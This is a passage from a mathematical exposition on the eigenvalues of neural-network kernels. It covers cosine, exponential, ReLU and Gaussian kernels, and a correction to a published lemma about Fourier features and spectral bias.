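This fixes the constants $C_1$ and $C_2$, which the proposition leaves open. The eigenfunction cos(b(x − ½)) has $C_1=\cos(b/2)$ and $C_2=\sin(b/2)$, and sin(b(x − ½)) has $C_1=-\sin(b/2)$ and $C_2=\cos(b/2)$. Each eigenvalue is the average over [0,1] of the square of its eigenfunction, as written here, so an eigenfunction that stays close to zero across the interval has a small eigenvalue, and the network learns it slowly.

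Each training time in the table is 4.6/λ, the time it takes the error in a mode to fall to 1% of its starting value.

| b | λ of cos(b(x − ½)) | λ of sin(b(x − ½)) | Time for the cosine | Time for the sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9992 | 0.00083 | 4.6 | 5,500 |
| 1 | 0.921 | 0.079 | 5.0 | 58 |
| π | 0.5 | 0.5 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 0.473 | 0.527 | 9.7 | 8.7 |

When b is a whole multiple of π, the two eigenvalues are equal and every combination of the sine and cosine is an eigenfunction. When sin b is negative, as at b = 10, the network learns the sine faster than the cosine.

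For small b, the series sin(b)/b ≈ 1 − b²/6 gives

$$\lambda_{\sin}\approx\frac{b^2}{12}.$$

At b = 1 this approximation gives 0.083, while the exact value is 0.079. When the interval covers only a small part of one wave, cos(by) is nearly 1 and sin(by) is nearly the straight line by, whose average square is b²/12. The network then learns the average level of the target almost at once but takes a time of about 55/b² to learn its slope, so halving b makes the slope take four times as long to learn.

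The ratio of the two eigenvalues determines the number of gradient descent steps. This ratio is about 1,200 at b = 0.1, 12 at b = 1 and 1.1 at b = 10.

### Functions the network never learns

If g is orthogonal to both cos(bx) and sin(bx), both integrals in the formula for Tg vanish, so g is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue zero. There are infinitely many such functions, and training never reduces an error made of them. *Degenerate Fredholm Equations* (Barnett, 2011) works through the kernel sin x · sin x' on [0, π], which has only one nonzero eigenvalue, π/2, with eigenfunction sin x. Every nonzero function orthogonal to sin x is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue zero.

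The same restriction applies to a finite training set. With 100 training points, the kernel matrix is 100 by 100, but at least 98 of its eigenvalues are zero. The network can fit the data exactly only if all the target values lie on a single wave of frequency b.

The target f(x) = x shows what this means for a function that is neither one of the two waves nor orthogonal to them. Suppose the network's output starts at zero. Training converges to the combination of cos(bx) and sin(bx) closest to x in mean square, and the rest of x remains as a permanent error. The root-mean-square size of x on [0,1] is 0.577, and that of the permanent error is

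| b | Permanent error |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 0.019 |
| π | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.556 |

At b = 10 the fully trained network has removed only about 4% of the error. At b = 0.1 it can match the line almost perfectly, since sin(by)/b is nearly y, but it learns very slowly. At time 100 its error is still 0.27, nearly all of it in the slope. The network with b = 1 has a larger permanent error than the one with b = 0.1 but learns much faster, and its error is about 0.02 by time 58. No value of b brings the permanent error to zero, because a straight line is not a sum of two waves of the same frequency.

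### Several frequencies

With m frequencies the kernel is the average of m cosines, and the addition formula splits it into 2m products. Neubauer and Ramlau (2024), in *Integral Equations and Boundary Value Problems*, prove that an integral operator with a square-integrable kernel has a finite-dimensional range exactly when its kernel is a finite sum of products of a function of x and a function of x'. The eigenvalue problem then reduces to a matrix with one row per product. For m cosines this matrix is 2m by 2m, so there are at most 2m nonzero eigenvalues. A kernel with infinitely many nonzero eigenvalues, such as the Gaussian, is not a finite sum of products, so no finite matrix gives its eigenvalues exactly.

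There are exactly 2m nonzero eigenvalues if the frequencies are nonzero and no two have the same absolute value, because the 2m waves are then linearly independent. A zero frequency contributes only one mode, a constant. Solutions to a University College Dublin exercise include an example, the kernel $k_0+k_1\cos(\theta-\theta')$ on [0, 2π], which has three eigenfunctions: a constant, cos θ and sin θ. In the notation used here, the constant has eigenvalue $2\pi k_0$, and cos θ and sin θ share the eigenvalue $\pi k_1$.

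Working from the midpoint again helps, because cosines and sines do not mix. The 2m by 2m matrix separates into one m by m block for the cosines and another for the sines. The entries for frequencies $b_j$ and $b_k$ are

$$\frac{1}{2m}\big[s(b_j-b_k)\pm s(b_j+b_k)\big],\qquad s(a)=\frac{\sin(a/2)}{a/2},\quad s(0)=1,$$

with the plus sign for cosines and the minus sign for sines. For m = 1 this returns the two eigenvalues above.

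With frequencies 1 and 10, the eigenvalues are 0.490, 0.266, 0.207 and 0.037, which add up to 1. The eigenfunctions now contain both frequencies. The fastest is roughly cos(y) − 0.34 cos(10y), and the slowest is roughly sin(y) + 0.10 sin(10y), which is nearly a straight line. The slowest mode's error takes until time 123 to fall to 1%, while every mode dominated by frequency 10 gets there by time 23. A low-frequency mode can be slow because, on an interval shorter than the wavelength, the sine part of a low-frequency wave is small everywhere, so its eigenvalue is small too.

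The nonzero eigenvalues average 1/(2m), but they are far from equal when m is large. Two frequencies that differ by much less than 1 give nearly identical waves on [0,1], so the difference between the waves has an eigenvalue close to zero. If the frequencies are drawn from a Gaussian distribution, the eigenvalues approach those of the Gaussian kernel as m grows, which fall faster than exponentially.

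### Why the general lemma fails

Wang and colleagues introduce their proposition with the lemma about the root-mean-square frequency, Lemma 3.1 of their December 2020 preprint. In one dimension it requires every eigenfunction with a nonzero eigenvalue to satisfy

$$g''(x)=-\bar B\,g(x),\qquad\bar B=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}b_k^2 .$$

For the frequencies 1 and 10, the common frequency $\sqrt{\bar B}$ would be about 7.1, which none of the four eigenfunctions contains.

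The proof starts correctly. Write $h_k(x)=\int_0^1\cos(b_k(x-x'))\,g(x')\,dx'$, so that the eigenvalue equation reads $\lambda g=\frac1m\sum_k h_k$. Differentiating it twice gives

$$\lambda g''(x)=-\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}b_k^2\,h_k(x).$$

The next line of the proof has $-\bar B\lambda g(x)$ on the right. This step takes the factor $b_k^2$ out of a sum over $k$, replacing the average of the products $b_k^2h_k$ with the average of the $b_k^2$ times the average of the $h_k$. The two agree when all the $b_k^2$ are equal, but not in general.

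A counterexample with two frequencies takes one line to check. Let $b_1=2\pi$ and $b_2=4\pi$. The waves sin(2πx) and sin(4πx) complete whole numbers of periods on [0,1], so each is orthogonal to every wave of the other frequency, and

$$\int_0^1\tfrac12\big[\cos2\pi(x-x')+\cos4\pi(x-x')\big]\sin(2\pi x')\,dx'=\tfrac14\sin(2\pi x).$$

The same holds for sin(4πx), also with eigenvalue ¼. The second derivative multiplies sin(2πx) by −4π² and sin(4πx) by −16π², but the lemma requires −10π² for both.

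The lemma in fact fails whenever two frequencies differ in absolute value. The eigenfunctions with nonzero eigenvalues span the same space as the waves $\cos(b_kx)$ and $\sin(b_kx)$. If all of them satisfied the lemma's equation, so would each wave, because the equation is linear. But differentiating $\cos(b_kx)$ twice multiplies it by $-b_k^2$, so every $b_k^2$ would have to equal $\bar B$. The argument works for inputs of any dimension, with the length of the frequency vector in place of $|b_k|$. In one dimension, the correct statement for two frequencies is a fourth-order equation,

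$$g''''+(b_1^2+b_2^2)\,g''+b_1^2b_2^2\,g=0,$$

and m distinct nonzero frequencies require an equation of order 2m.

The proposition about a single frequency is unaffected. Its proof uses the lemma only for m = 1, where there is nothing to average, and the split into two products gives the form of the eigenfunctions without it. The paper appeared in *Computer Methods in Applied Mechanics and Engineering* in October 2021. Anyone citing the lemma from the journal should check its statement there first.

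### What the gap between the eigenvalues measures

In the proposition, the gap between the two eigenvalues is sin(b)/b. Wang and colleagues draw b from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, so a larger σ tends to give a larger b, faster-oscillating eigenfunctions and a narrower gap. They conclude from this that Fourier features may overcome spectral bias and speed up the learning of high frequencies.

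The gap narrows on average as σ grows. The mean of the signed difference $\lambda_{\cos}-\lambda_{\sin}$ over the random b is 0.86 for σ = 1 and 0.13 for σ = 10. The gap does not shrink steadily as b itself grows. It is zero at b = π, but the eigenvalues are 0.39 and 0.61 at b = 4.5.

However, both eigenvalues belong to the same frequency, b. The gap between them measures how evenly the network learns the cosine and the sine at that frequency. It does not measure spectral bias, which is a difference in learning speed between frequencies, because this kernel has only one. Raising b from 1 to 10 replaces the only frequency the network can represent with a higher one, as the poor fit to f(x) = x at b = 10 shows.

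A kernel with two frequencies separates the two effects. Let

$$K(u)=0.99\cos(2\pi u)+0.01\cos(20\pi u).$$

Both waves fit the interval a whole number of times, so the sine and cosine at each frequency have equal eigenvalues, 0.495 at the low frequency and 0.005 at the high one. The error falls to 1% by time 9 at the low frequency but only by time 920 at the high one. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5 instead, all four eigenvalues are 0.25 and the network learns both frequencies at the same speed. The gap within each pair is zero in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether the network learns one frequency faster than the other.

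The network therefore learns high frequencies quickly when the kernel gives them enough weight compared with low ones. For a stationary kernel on a uniform periodic grid, Zhao and colleagues equate spectral bias with eigenvalues that fall rapidly as frequency increases. Li and Pathak found that, as expected, lowering σ slowed the learning of higher frequencies in networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on top of the features.

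The advice to raise σ when the target has high frequencies is thus sound, though not because of the gap. A numerical check by Wang and colleagues also supports it. They put Fourier features in front of an untrained network with four layers of 100 units and computed its kernel matrix at 100 equally spaced points. With σ = 10, the eigenvalues shrank much more slowly from one mode to the next than with σ = 1, and the leading eigenvectors oscillated faster. A kernel with a single frequency cannot show this change in decay across all the modes.

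## Power-law decay: the exponential kernel and ReLU networks

Unlike the cosine kernel, which has only two nonzero eigenvalues, the exponential kernel, K(u) = exp(−c|u|), has infinitely many. It is one of the few kernels whose eigenvalue problem on an interval can be solved exactly. A network with fixed random frequencies has this kernel in the wide limit if the frequencies follow a Cauchy distribution of scale c. The eigenvalues of the exponential kernel and of ReLU networks' kernels fall as 1/n² because these kernels have a kink at x = x'.

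### From an integral equation to a differential equation

Split the integral at x' = x to get rid of the absolute value:

$$\lambda g(x)=e^{-cx}\int_0^xe^{cx'}g(x')\,dx'+e^{cx}\int_x^1e^{-cx'}g(x')\,dx'.$$

Now differentiate. The moving limits of the two integrals contribute g(x) and −g(x), which cancel, so

$$\lambda g'(x)=-c\,e^{-cx}\int_0^xe^{cx'}g(x')\,dx'+c\,e^{cx}\int_x^1e^{-cx'}g(x')\,dx'.$$

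In the second derivative the moving limits contribute −2c·g(x), and the remaining terms are c² times the right-hand side of the original equation:

$$\lambda g''=c^2\lambda g-2c\,g.$$

If λ were zero, this would force g = 0. The exponential kernel therefore has no eigenvalue equal to zero, and training in the kernel regime eventually removes every error, which the cosine kernel can't do. For λ > 0 the equation becomes

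$$g''=-\omega^2g,\qquad \lambda=\frac{2c}{\omega^2+c^2}.$$

Any sine or cosine solves this differential equation, so the boundary must decide which values of ω are allowed. At x = 0 the integral from 0 to x vanishes, and comparing the formulas for g and g' gives g'(0) = c·g(0). At x = 1 the other integral vanishes, which gives g'(1) = −c·g(1). These conditions also rule out a negative or zero ω². Multiplying the differential equation by g and integrating by parts gives

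$$\omega^2\int_0^1g^2\,dx=\int_0^1g'^2\,dx+c\,\big(g(0)^2+g(1)^2\big)>0 .$$

As with the cosine kernel, it helps to measure position from the midpoint, y = x − ½. The eigenfunctions are then cos(ωy) with ω·tan(ω/2) = c, and sin(ωy) with ω·cot(ω/2) = −c. Neither equation has a solution in elementary functions, but both are cases of a single one:

$$\omega_n=(n-1)\pi+2\arctan\frac{c}{\omega_n},\qquad n=1,2,3,\dots$$

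The left side increases with ω and the right side decreases, so each n has exactly one solution, which lies between (n − 1)π and nπ. Odd n gives the cosines and even n the sines.

The exponential kernel has spectral density S(ω) = 2c/(ω² + c²), so each mode's eigenvalue is exactly the spectral density at that mode's frequency. For this kernel, the edges of the interval affect the eigenvalues only by determining which frequencies occur.

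### The eigenvalues for c = 1

| n | Eigenfunction | ω | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cosine | 1.307 | 0.739 |
| 2 | sine | 3.673 | 0.138 |
| 3 | cosine | 6.585 | 0.0451 |
| 4 | sine | 9.632 | 0.0213 |
| 5 | cosine | 12.723 | 0.0123 |

The first eigenfunction is a flat hump, about 20% lower at the ends of the interval than in the middle. The five eigenvalues add up to 0.956. All the eigenvalues sum to K(0) = 1, so the rest add up to only 0.044. The fifth mode takes 60 times as long to learn as the first.

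For large n, arctan(c/ω) is nearly c/ω, so ω² is nearly (n − 1)²π² + 4c and

$$\lambda_n\approx\frac{2c}{(n-1)^2\pi^2+4c+c^2}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{2c}{\pi^2n^2}.$$

At n = 5 the middle expression already agrees with the exact value to three digits. Doubling n divides the eigenvalue by about four.

The size of c sets where this decay begins. If c = 100, the kernel's range is a hundredth of the interval. The first eigenvalue is 0.0200 and the 32nd is 0.0101, so the network learns the first thirty or so modes at similar speeds. Beyond that, ω exceeds c and the eigenvalues approach 1/n² decay. The first eigenvalue is only 11 times the hundredth, compared with about 36,000 times for c = 1. A short-range kernel spreads its fixed sum of eigenvalues over many more modes, but the decay exponent is still 2.

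The same integration by parts gives the RKHS norm without any reference to modes. It shows that $1/\lambda_n$ equals the expression below for a single normalised eigenfunction and that the cross terms between different eigenfunctions vanish, so for any g in the space

$$\sum_n\frac{c_n^2}{\lambda_n}=\frac1{2c}\int_0^1\big(g'^2+c^2g^2\big)dx+\frac12\big(g(0)^2+g(1)^2\big),$$

where $c_n$ is the coefficient of g on mode n. The RKHS consists of the functions with a square-integrable first derivative. It contains functions with corners, such as |x − ½|.

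### Widom's rule for counting eigenvalues

Most stationary kernels have no such exact solution. In 1963 Harold Widom proved a rule that gives the tail of the spectrum directly from the spectral density. Let p(x) be the density of the inputs. The number N(ε) of eigenvalues larger than ε is, for small ε, approximately

$$N(\varepsilon)\approx\frac1{2\pi}\,\text{area}\big\{(x,\omega):\;p(x)\,S(\omega)>\varepsilon\big\}.$$

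The factor 1/2π belongs to the convention in which ω counts radians. It disappears if frequency counts full waves.

Far from the edges, the integral operator multiplies a wave of frequency ω near position x by about p(x)S(ω). An interval of length L has room for roughly 2WL/2π independent functions with frequencies between −W and W. The rule therefore estimates the number of eigenvalues above ε as the area of the region of (x, ω) where p(x)S(ω) exceeds ε, divided by 2π.

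For the exponential kernel with uniform inputs, S(ω) exceeds ε when |ω| is below W = √(2c/ε − c²), so the rule gives N(ε) ≈ W/π. The exact answer is the number of solutions $\omega_n$ below W. Since there is exactly one solution between each (n − 1)π and nπ, the rule is never off by more than one eigenvalue, whatever ε is. Setting N = n and solving for ε turns the count into an estimate of the n-th eigenvalue, 2c/(c² + π²n²). For c = 1:

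| n | Exact λ | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.739 | 0.184 |
| 2 | 0.138 | 0.0494 |
| 5 | 0.0123 | 0.00807 |
| 10 | 0.00249 | 0.00202 |
| 100 | 0.0000207 | 0.0000203 |

An error of one in the mode count substantially changes the estimate for the first mode but barely affects the hundredth. The rule's estimates sum to 0.31 for c = 1, because it greatly underestimates the leading eigenvalue, and to 0.99 for c = 100. The rule works from the first mode onwards when the interval is long compared with the kernel's range.

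The rule also covers uneven inputs. For a spectral density that falls like 2c/ω², the area calculation gives

$$\lambda_n\approx\frac{2c}{\pi^2n^2}\Big(\int_0^1\sqrt{p(x)}\,dx\Big)^2 .$$

*L2-Small Deviations for Weighted Stationary Processes* (Lifshits and Nazarov, 2018) proves a formula of this kind, including its constant, for periodic kernels whose Fourier coefficients fall as a power of the frequency. One of its examples has coefficients proportional to 1/(c² + (2πk)²), which is the spectrum of the exponential kernel wrapped around a circle of length 1. The integral of √p is at most 1, and it equals 1 only for uniform inputs. The tail eigenvalues are 8/9 as large as for uniform inputs when p(x) = 2x, and half as large when the inputs are uniform on one half of the interval, but the exponent is the same in both cases.

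Widom's theorem needs conditions on S, which Burt, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2020), in *Convergence of Sparse Variational Inference in Gaussian Processes Regression*, list for inputs that have a density on a bounded region. In one dimension they amount to the following:

- S rises up to some frequency and falls after it.
- If two frequencies grow without limit and the gap between them becomes negligible relative to their size, the ratio of their spectral densities tends to 1.
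- If two frequencies grow without limit and one becomes negligible relative to the other, the density at the larger frequency becomes negligible relative to the density at the smaller one. (The published appendix prints this last ratio upside down, and no decaying density could satisfy it in that form.)

The density 2c/(ω² + c²) meets all three conditions. The Gaussian kernel fails the condition on nearby frequencies. Its spectral density is proportional to exp(−ω²/(2σ²)), so the ratio of its values at ω and ω + 1 is exp((2ω + 1)/(2σ²)), which grows without limit instead of approaching 1. Widom treated faster-decaying densities, for uniform inputs, in a separate 1964 paper.

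### The kink in the ReLU kernel

For inputs on a circle, the tangent kernel of a ReLU network is stationary, and its eigenvalues are its Fourier coefficients. Take one hidden layer without biases and train only the hidden weights. Let θ, between 0 and π, be the angle between two inputs. The kernel is

$$K(\theta)=\frac{\pi-\theta}{2\pi}\,\cos\theta .$$

The factor (π − θ)/2π is the fraction of hidden units that are active at both inputs. A ReLU unit is active on one half of the circle, and turning the input by a small angle θ switches a fraction θ/π of all units on or off. Because this fraction is proportional to θ rather than θ², the kernel falls in a straight line on either side of θ = 0, which gives it a kink there.

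To see what the kink does to the eigenvalues, integrate by parts twice. For frequency k ≥ 1,

$$\lambda_{(k)}=\frac1\pi\int_0^\pi K(\theta)\cos(k\theta)\,d\theta=\frac{(-1)^kK'(\pi)-K'(0)}{\pi k^2}-\frac1{\pi k^2}\int_0^\pi K''(\theta)\cos(k\theta)\,d\theta ,$$

where K'(0) is the slope just to the right of zero. The last integral tends to zero as k grows, because the oscillations of the cosine cancel. What remains is 1/k² times the slopes at θ = 0 and θ = π. A kernel that is smooth all the way around the circle has zero slope at both places, because it is even, and its eigenvalues fall faster. The exponential kernel has slope −c at zero distance and obeys the same law.

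### Frequencies that a network without biases misses

The bias-free kernel has a second kink at θ = π. Its slope is −1/(2π) just to the right of zero and 1/(2π) just to the left of π. In the formula above, the contributions of the two kinks add when k is even and cancel when k is odd. Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) computed the coefficients exactly in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* and found that they are zero for odd k ≥ 3.

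No sum of units ReLU(w·x), where w is a weight vector and x is a point on the circle, contains a wave of frequency 3, however wide the network is. This is because ReLU(z) equals z/2 + |z|/2. With z = w·x, the term z/2 is a wave of frequency 1, and the term |z|/2 takes the same value at opposite points, so it contains only even frequencies.

Basri and colleagues fix this by adding a trainable bias, initialized at zero, to each hidden unit. The kernel becomes (1 + cos θ)(π − θ)/(4π). The factor 1 + cos θ vanishes at θ = π and removes the kink there. The table gives the eigenvalues on a circle with uniform weight. For k ≥ 1, these are half the cosine coefficients that Basri and colleagues list.

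| Frequency k | Without bias | With bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.101 | 0.176 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.113 |
| 2 | 0.0563 | 0.0281 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.00563 |
| 4 | 0.00766 | 0.00383 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.00203 |
| large k | 1/(π²k²) if even, 0 if odd | 1/(2π²k²) |

Both kernels have K(0) = ½, so both columns have the same sum when each frequency from 1 upwards is counted twice, for its sine and its cosine. Both kernels also vanish at θ = π, so the even and odd frequencies each contribute half of that sum in each column. The bias moves weight only within each group, from frequency 1 to the higher odd frequencies and from the higher even frequencies to frequency 0.

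A network can fit a finite training set even when it cannot produce the target's frequency. Basri and colleagues fitted a bias-free network with 2,000 hidden units to 51 points of the function cos 3θ, training only the output weights. The network matched every point and oscillated wildly in between. If the 51 points are equally spaced, cos 3θ and cos 48θ take the same values at all of them, and the network can produce cos 48θ because 48 is even. The kernel matrix therefore has a positive eigenvalue for this pattern. Divided by the number of points, it is about 0.0001, nearly 600 times smaller than the eigenvalue of frequency 2. The integral operator's eigenvalue for cos 3θ is zero, so the positive matrix eigenvalue does not mean that the network can learn cos 3θ between the points.

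The 1/k² law also held for real networks with biases. Basri and colleagues measured training times that grew roughly as the square of the frequency, both for networks with one hidden layer and for deeper ones.

### What depth changes

Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026), in *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, state the eigenvalues on the circle for a network of depth D with biases as a bracket,

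$$\frac{c_1D^2}{k^2}\le\lambda_{(k)}\le\frac{c_2D^2}{k^2},$$

which they assemble from work by Bietti and Mairal (2019) and Bietti and Bach (2021). Depth multiplies the eigenvalues but leaves the exponent at 2, a result that Bietti and Bach summarised as "deep equals shallow".

The recursion for the kernel shows where D² comes from. Under the usual scaling, which keeps the typical size of the signal constant from layer to layer, and with all layers trained, each new layer turns the kernel Θ and a second function Σ into

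$$\Theta_{\text{new}}=\Theta\cdot\kappa_0(\Sigma)+\Sigma_{\text{new}},\qquad\Sigma_{\text{new}}=\kappa_1(\Sigma),$$

starting from Θ = Σ = cos θ. Here Σ measures how similar two inputs look to the units of a layer. In terms of the angle,

$$\kappa_0(\cos\theta)=1-\frac{\theta}{\pi},\qquad\kappa_1(\cos\theta)=\cos\theta+\frac{\sin\theta-\theta\cos\theta}{\pi}.$$

The function κ₀ has a kink of slope −1/π at zero, while κ₁ has no kink because sin θ − θ cos θ has leading term θ³/3. Each layer therefore adds 1 to the value of Θ at θ = 0 and makes the kink steeper by the previous value divided by π. After D hidden layers, the value is D + 1 and the slope is −D(D + 1)/(2π). By the formula for the Fourier coefficients, the kink contributes D(D + 1)/(2π²k²) to the eigenvalue of frequency k. Composing smooth and kinked functions never makes the singularity at zero sharper than a kink, so depth doesn't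 change the exponent.

The bracket can't hold at every frequency with constants independent of D. Its lower bound would make the eigenvalues add up to at least a constant times D², but they add up to the kernel's value at zero, which grows only in proportion to D. A deep network's kernel has a narrow peak of width about 1/D, and the D²/k² law applies to frequencies well above D.

The total grows like D and the tail like D², so a high frequency's share of the total grows in proportion to the depth. This share is about ten times larger with ten hidden layers than with one. At the largest stable step size, deeper networks therefore learn very high frequencies somewhat faster, but among these, a frequency ten times higher still takes a hundred times as many steps to learn.

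Depth also removes the zero eigenvalues that a ReLU network with one hidden layer has when it lacks biases. With two hidden layers and no biases, the kink at θ = 0 has slope −3/π and the one at θ = π has slope 1/(2π), so their contributions no longer cancel at odd k. The eigenvalues are then close to 3.5/(π²k²) for large even k and 2.5/(π²k²) for large odd k.

Ganguli and Constantinescu also point out that the ReLU tangent kernel on the circle has the same RKHS as the exponential kernel, often called the Laplace kernel. They use this to derive how many examples the kernel needs to learn rapidly oscillating targets.

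### From the circle to the interval

On an interval the ReLU kernel is not stationary. For one hidden layer with standard Gaussian weights and biases, all of them trained, its formula simplifies on [0,1], because the product of the lengths of (x, 1) and (x', 1) and the sine of the angle between them is just |x − x'|, and the product of the lengths and the cosine is 1 + xx':

$$K(x,x')=1+xx'+\frac1{2\pi}\Big(|x-x'|-2(1+xx')\,\big|\arctan x-\arctan x'\big|\Big).$$

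Expanding the arctangents around x = x' gives

$$K(x,x')=1+xx'-\frac{|x-x'|}{2\pi}+\frac{|x-x'|^3}{3\pi(1+xx')^2}-\dots$$

Although the height of the kernel varies, its kink has the same slope, 1/(2π), everywhere. The term 1 + xx' has only two nonzero eigenvalues, and the cubic term has eigenvalues that fall like 1/n⁴, so neither affects the leading behaviour of the tail. The exponential kernel with c = 1/(2π) has the same kink, and its eigenvalues approach 2c/(π²n²). The eigenvalues of the ReLU kernel on [0,1] therefore approach

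$$\lambda_n\approx\frac1{\pi^3n^2}\approx\frac{0.032}{n^2}.$$

According to Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) in *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates of a Class of Neural-Network Related Kernel*, Lai and colleagues (2023) were the first to prove the 1/n² rate on an interval, for networks with one hidden layer. Their proof relied on the explicit formula for the kernel, which becomes unwieldy for deeper networks and for inputs with several coordinates.

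Li and colleagues prove a general result. For a ReLU network with two or more hidden layers and inputs with d coordinates, the n-th eigenvalue lies between two constant multiples of

$$n^{-(d+1)/d}.$$

On an interval, d = 1 and the exponent is 2. The input density can have almost any shape, as long as it has no wild discontinuities and falls fast enough at large distances. Any continuous density on [0,1] qualifies.

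Their proof maps each input x to the direction of the vector (x, 1), a point on the upper half of a sphere in d + 1 dimensions. The kernel of two inputs is then a function of the angle between their vectors, multiplied by the vectors' lengths. Moving the lengths into the input density doesn't change any eigenvalue. The remaining kernel has known eigenvalues on the whole sphere, but the inputs cover only part of it. For d = 1, the interval [0,1] becomes a 45-degree arc of a circle.

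The difficult step is to show that restricting the inputs to part of the sphere does not change the rate of decay. Widom had shown this for stationary kernels on a circle and on its higher-dimensional analogue, the torus, and Li and colleagues extend it to spheres. They cut the sphere into m identical pieces, which all have the same eigenvalues. Interactions between pieces contribute only a vanishing fraction of the eigenvalues above a small threshold, so each piece has about 1/m of the eigenvalues above that threshold. Dividing the count by m changes the constant in the power law but not the exponent.

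To check the theorem numerically, Li and colleagues computed kernel matrices for 1,000 random points. For uniform inputs, they fitted a power law to the eigenvalues from the 50th to the 200th. Their table covers networks with two, three and four hidden layers and four input distributions:

| Input coordinates d | Predicted exponent | Fitted exponents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.28 to 1.34 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.21 to 1.26 |
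| 5 | 1.20 | 1.06 to 1.23 |

The agreement is close for three and four coordinates but looser for five, where the lowest value comes from the deepest network with normally distributed inputs. The theorem concerns the limit of large n, and in five dimensions 200 eigenvalues cover only a few distinct frequencies, so a fit over this range is a weak test of it. The table omits the interval, where the explicit formula gives the exponent for one hidden layer.

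High frequencies do not become easier to learn as d grows, even though the exponent (d + 1)/d falls towards 1. On a sphere of dimension d, the eigenvalue of frequency k falls like $k^{-(d+1)}$, which is faster in higher dimensions. The number of modes up to frequency k also grows faster, like $k^d$, so the eigenvalues fall more slowly when counted mode by mode.

### Smoother activations

If the kink produces the 1/k² law, a smoother activation should give faster decay. The simplest example is the squared ReLU, max(0, x)². Its derivative is twice the ReLU, so the hidden weights contribute a multiple of cos θ · κ₁(cos θ) to the kernel. The first singular term of κ₁ is θ³/(3π), whose third derivative jumps at zero. Two more integrations by parts give another factor of 1/k², so the eigenvalues decay like 1/k⁴.

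For infinitely differentiable activations no power law holds. Murray, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the spectrum of the NTK via a power series expansion*, write the kernel for inputs on a sphere as a power series in the dot product, $K=\sum_pc_p(x\cdot x')^p$. For networks with one hidden layer, the coefficients behave as follows for large p:

| Activation | Coefficient $c_p$ |
|---|---|
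| ReLU, with biases | proportional to $p^{-3/2}$ |
| tanh | at most of order $\exp(-\tfrac{\pi}{2}\sqrt{p-1})$ |
| Gaussian bump of standard deviation s, with biases | proportional to $p^{1/2}(1+s^2)^{-p}$ |

Murray and colleagues convert these into eigenvalues for spheres of dimension two and higher. The conversion is elementary on the circle, where the dot product is cos θ. The Fourier coefficient of $\cos^p\theta$ at frequency k is $2^{-p}\binom{p}{(p-k)/2}$ when p − k is even and nonnegative, and zero otherwise. This is at most exp(−k²/(2p)), so a power p contributes more than an exponentially small amount to frequency k only if p is at least of order k².

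For ReLU, the coefficients with p above k² are still large enough to give a sum of order 1/k², in agreement with the kink argument. For tanh, they have become tiny by then, and the largest contribution comes from a compromise at p of order $k^{4/3}$. Up to a power of k, this gives

$$\lambda_{(k)}\lesssim\exp\!\big(-2.0\,k^{2/3}\big).$$

This is only an upper bound, because Murray and colleagues bound the tanh coefficients from above. It is sharper than the exp(−(π/2)√k) bound from their general result for higher-dimensional spheres.

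For the Gaussian bump with s = 1, the same sum can be evaluated exactly up to powers of k. Each eigenvalue is about 2 − √3 ≈ 0.27 times the one at the next lower frequency, so the eigenvalues fall by a factor of roughly 100,000 between frequencies 1 and 10, compared with about 100 for a pure 1/k² law.

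## The Gaussian kernel: eigenvalues that fall faster than exponentially

The Gaussian kernel K(u) = exp(−u²/(2ℓ²)), the wide limit of a network with fixed Gaussian random frequencies, has derivatives of every order. Its eigenvalues fall faster than any power of n, and on a bounded interval they fall faster than any geometric sequence. Nobody has found a simple closed form for them on [0,1]. The method that solves the exponential kernel fails because each derivative of the Gaussian brings down another factor of x − x', so no derivative is a constant multiple of the kernel. Hayakawa, Oberhauser and Lyons (2021), in *Positively Weighted Kernel Quadrature via Subsampling*, note that the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions are not available for a general kernel and input distribution. For the Gaussian kernel, though, bounds, limiting cases and numerical computation come close to an exact answer.

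### An upper bound from a power series

Measure position from the midpoint again, with y between −R and R, so that R = ½ for the unit interval. Multiplying out the square in the exponent gives

$$K(y-y')=e^{-y^2/(2\ell^2)}\,e^{-y'^2/(2\ell^2)}\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac{(yy')^k}{k!\,\ell^{2k}} .$$

Each term is a product of a function of y and the same function of y', so the first n − 1 terms together have at most n − 1 nonzero eigenvalues. The n-th eigenvalue of K therefore can't exceed the largest eigenvalue of the remaining terms, which in turn can't exceed their sum. That sum is the average of the remainder over the diagonal y = y'. With t = y²/ℓ², the remainder on the diagonal is

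$$e^{-t}\sum_{k\ge n-1}\frac{t^k}{k!}\;\le\;\frac{t^{\,n-1}}{(n-1)!},$$

and since t is at most (R/ℓ)²,

$$\lambda_n\le\frac{(R/\ell)^{2(n-1)}}{(n-1)!}.$$

The bound holds for every distribution of inputs on the interval. For uniform inputs, the average of $y^{2(n-1)}$ is smaller than its maximum by a factor of 2n − 1, so the bound improves by the same factor.

The factorial makes the bound fall faster than any geometric sequence, but only once n is large enough. For ℓ = 0.1, R/ℓ is 5 and the bound stays above 1 until the 66th mode. A bound above 1 is uninformative because the eigenvalues sum to 1. The series works well when the length scale is comparable to the length of the interval or longer.

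### Long length scales and Legendre polynomials

When ℓ is large, the terms of the series shrink quickly and the factors exp(−y²/(2ℓ²)) are close to 1. The first term is nearly the constant 1, so the first eigenfunction is nearly constant and its eigenvalue is close to 1. The second term is yy'/ℓ². Its function y is orthogonal to the constant, so it is nearly the second eigenfunction. The third term contains y², which is not orthogonal to the constant. The constant part of y² only slightly changes the first mode, which is far larger, and the remainder, y² − 1/12, is nearly the third eigenfunction.

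Continuing in this way makes each power orthogonal to all the lower ones. The results are the Legendre polynomials, the standard orthogonal polynomials for uniform weight on an interval, here shifted to [0,1]. The eigenvalue of each new mode is the mean square of what is left of yⁿ, multiplied by the coefficient 1/(n! ℓ²ⁿ) from the series. On an interval of length 1 the mean square is

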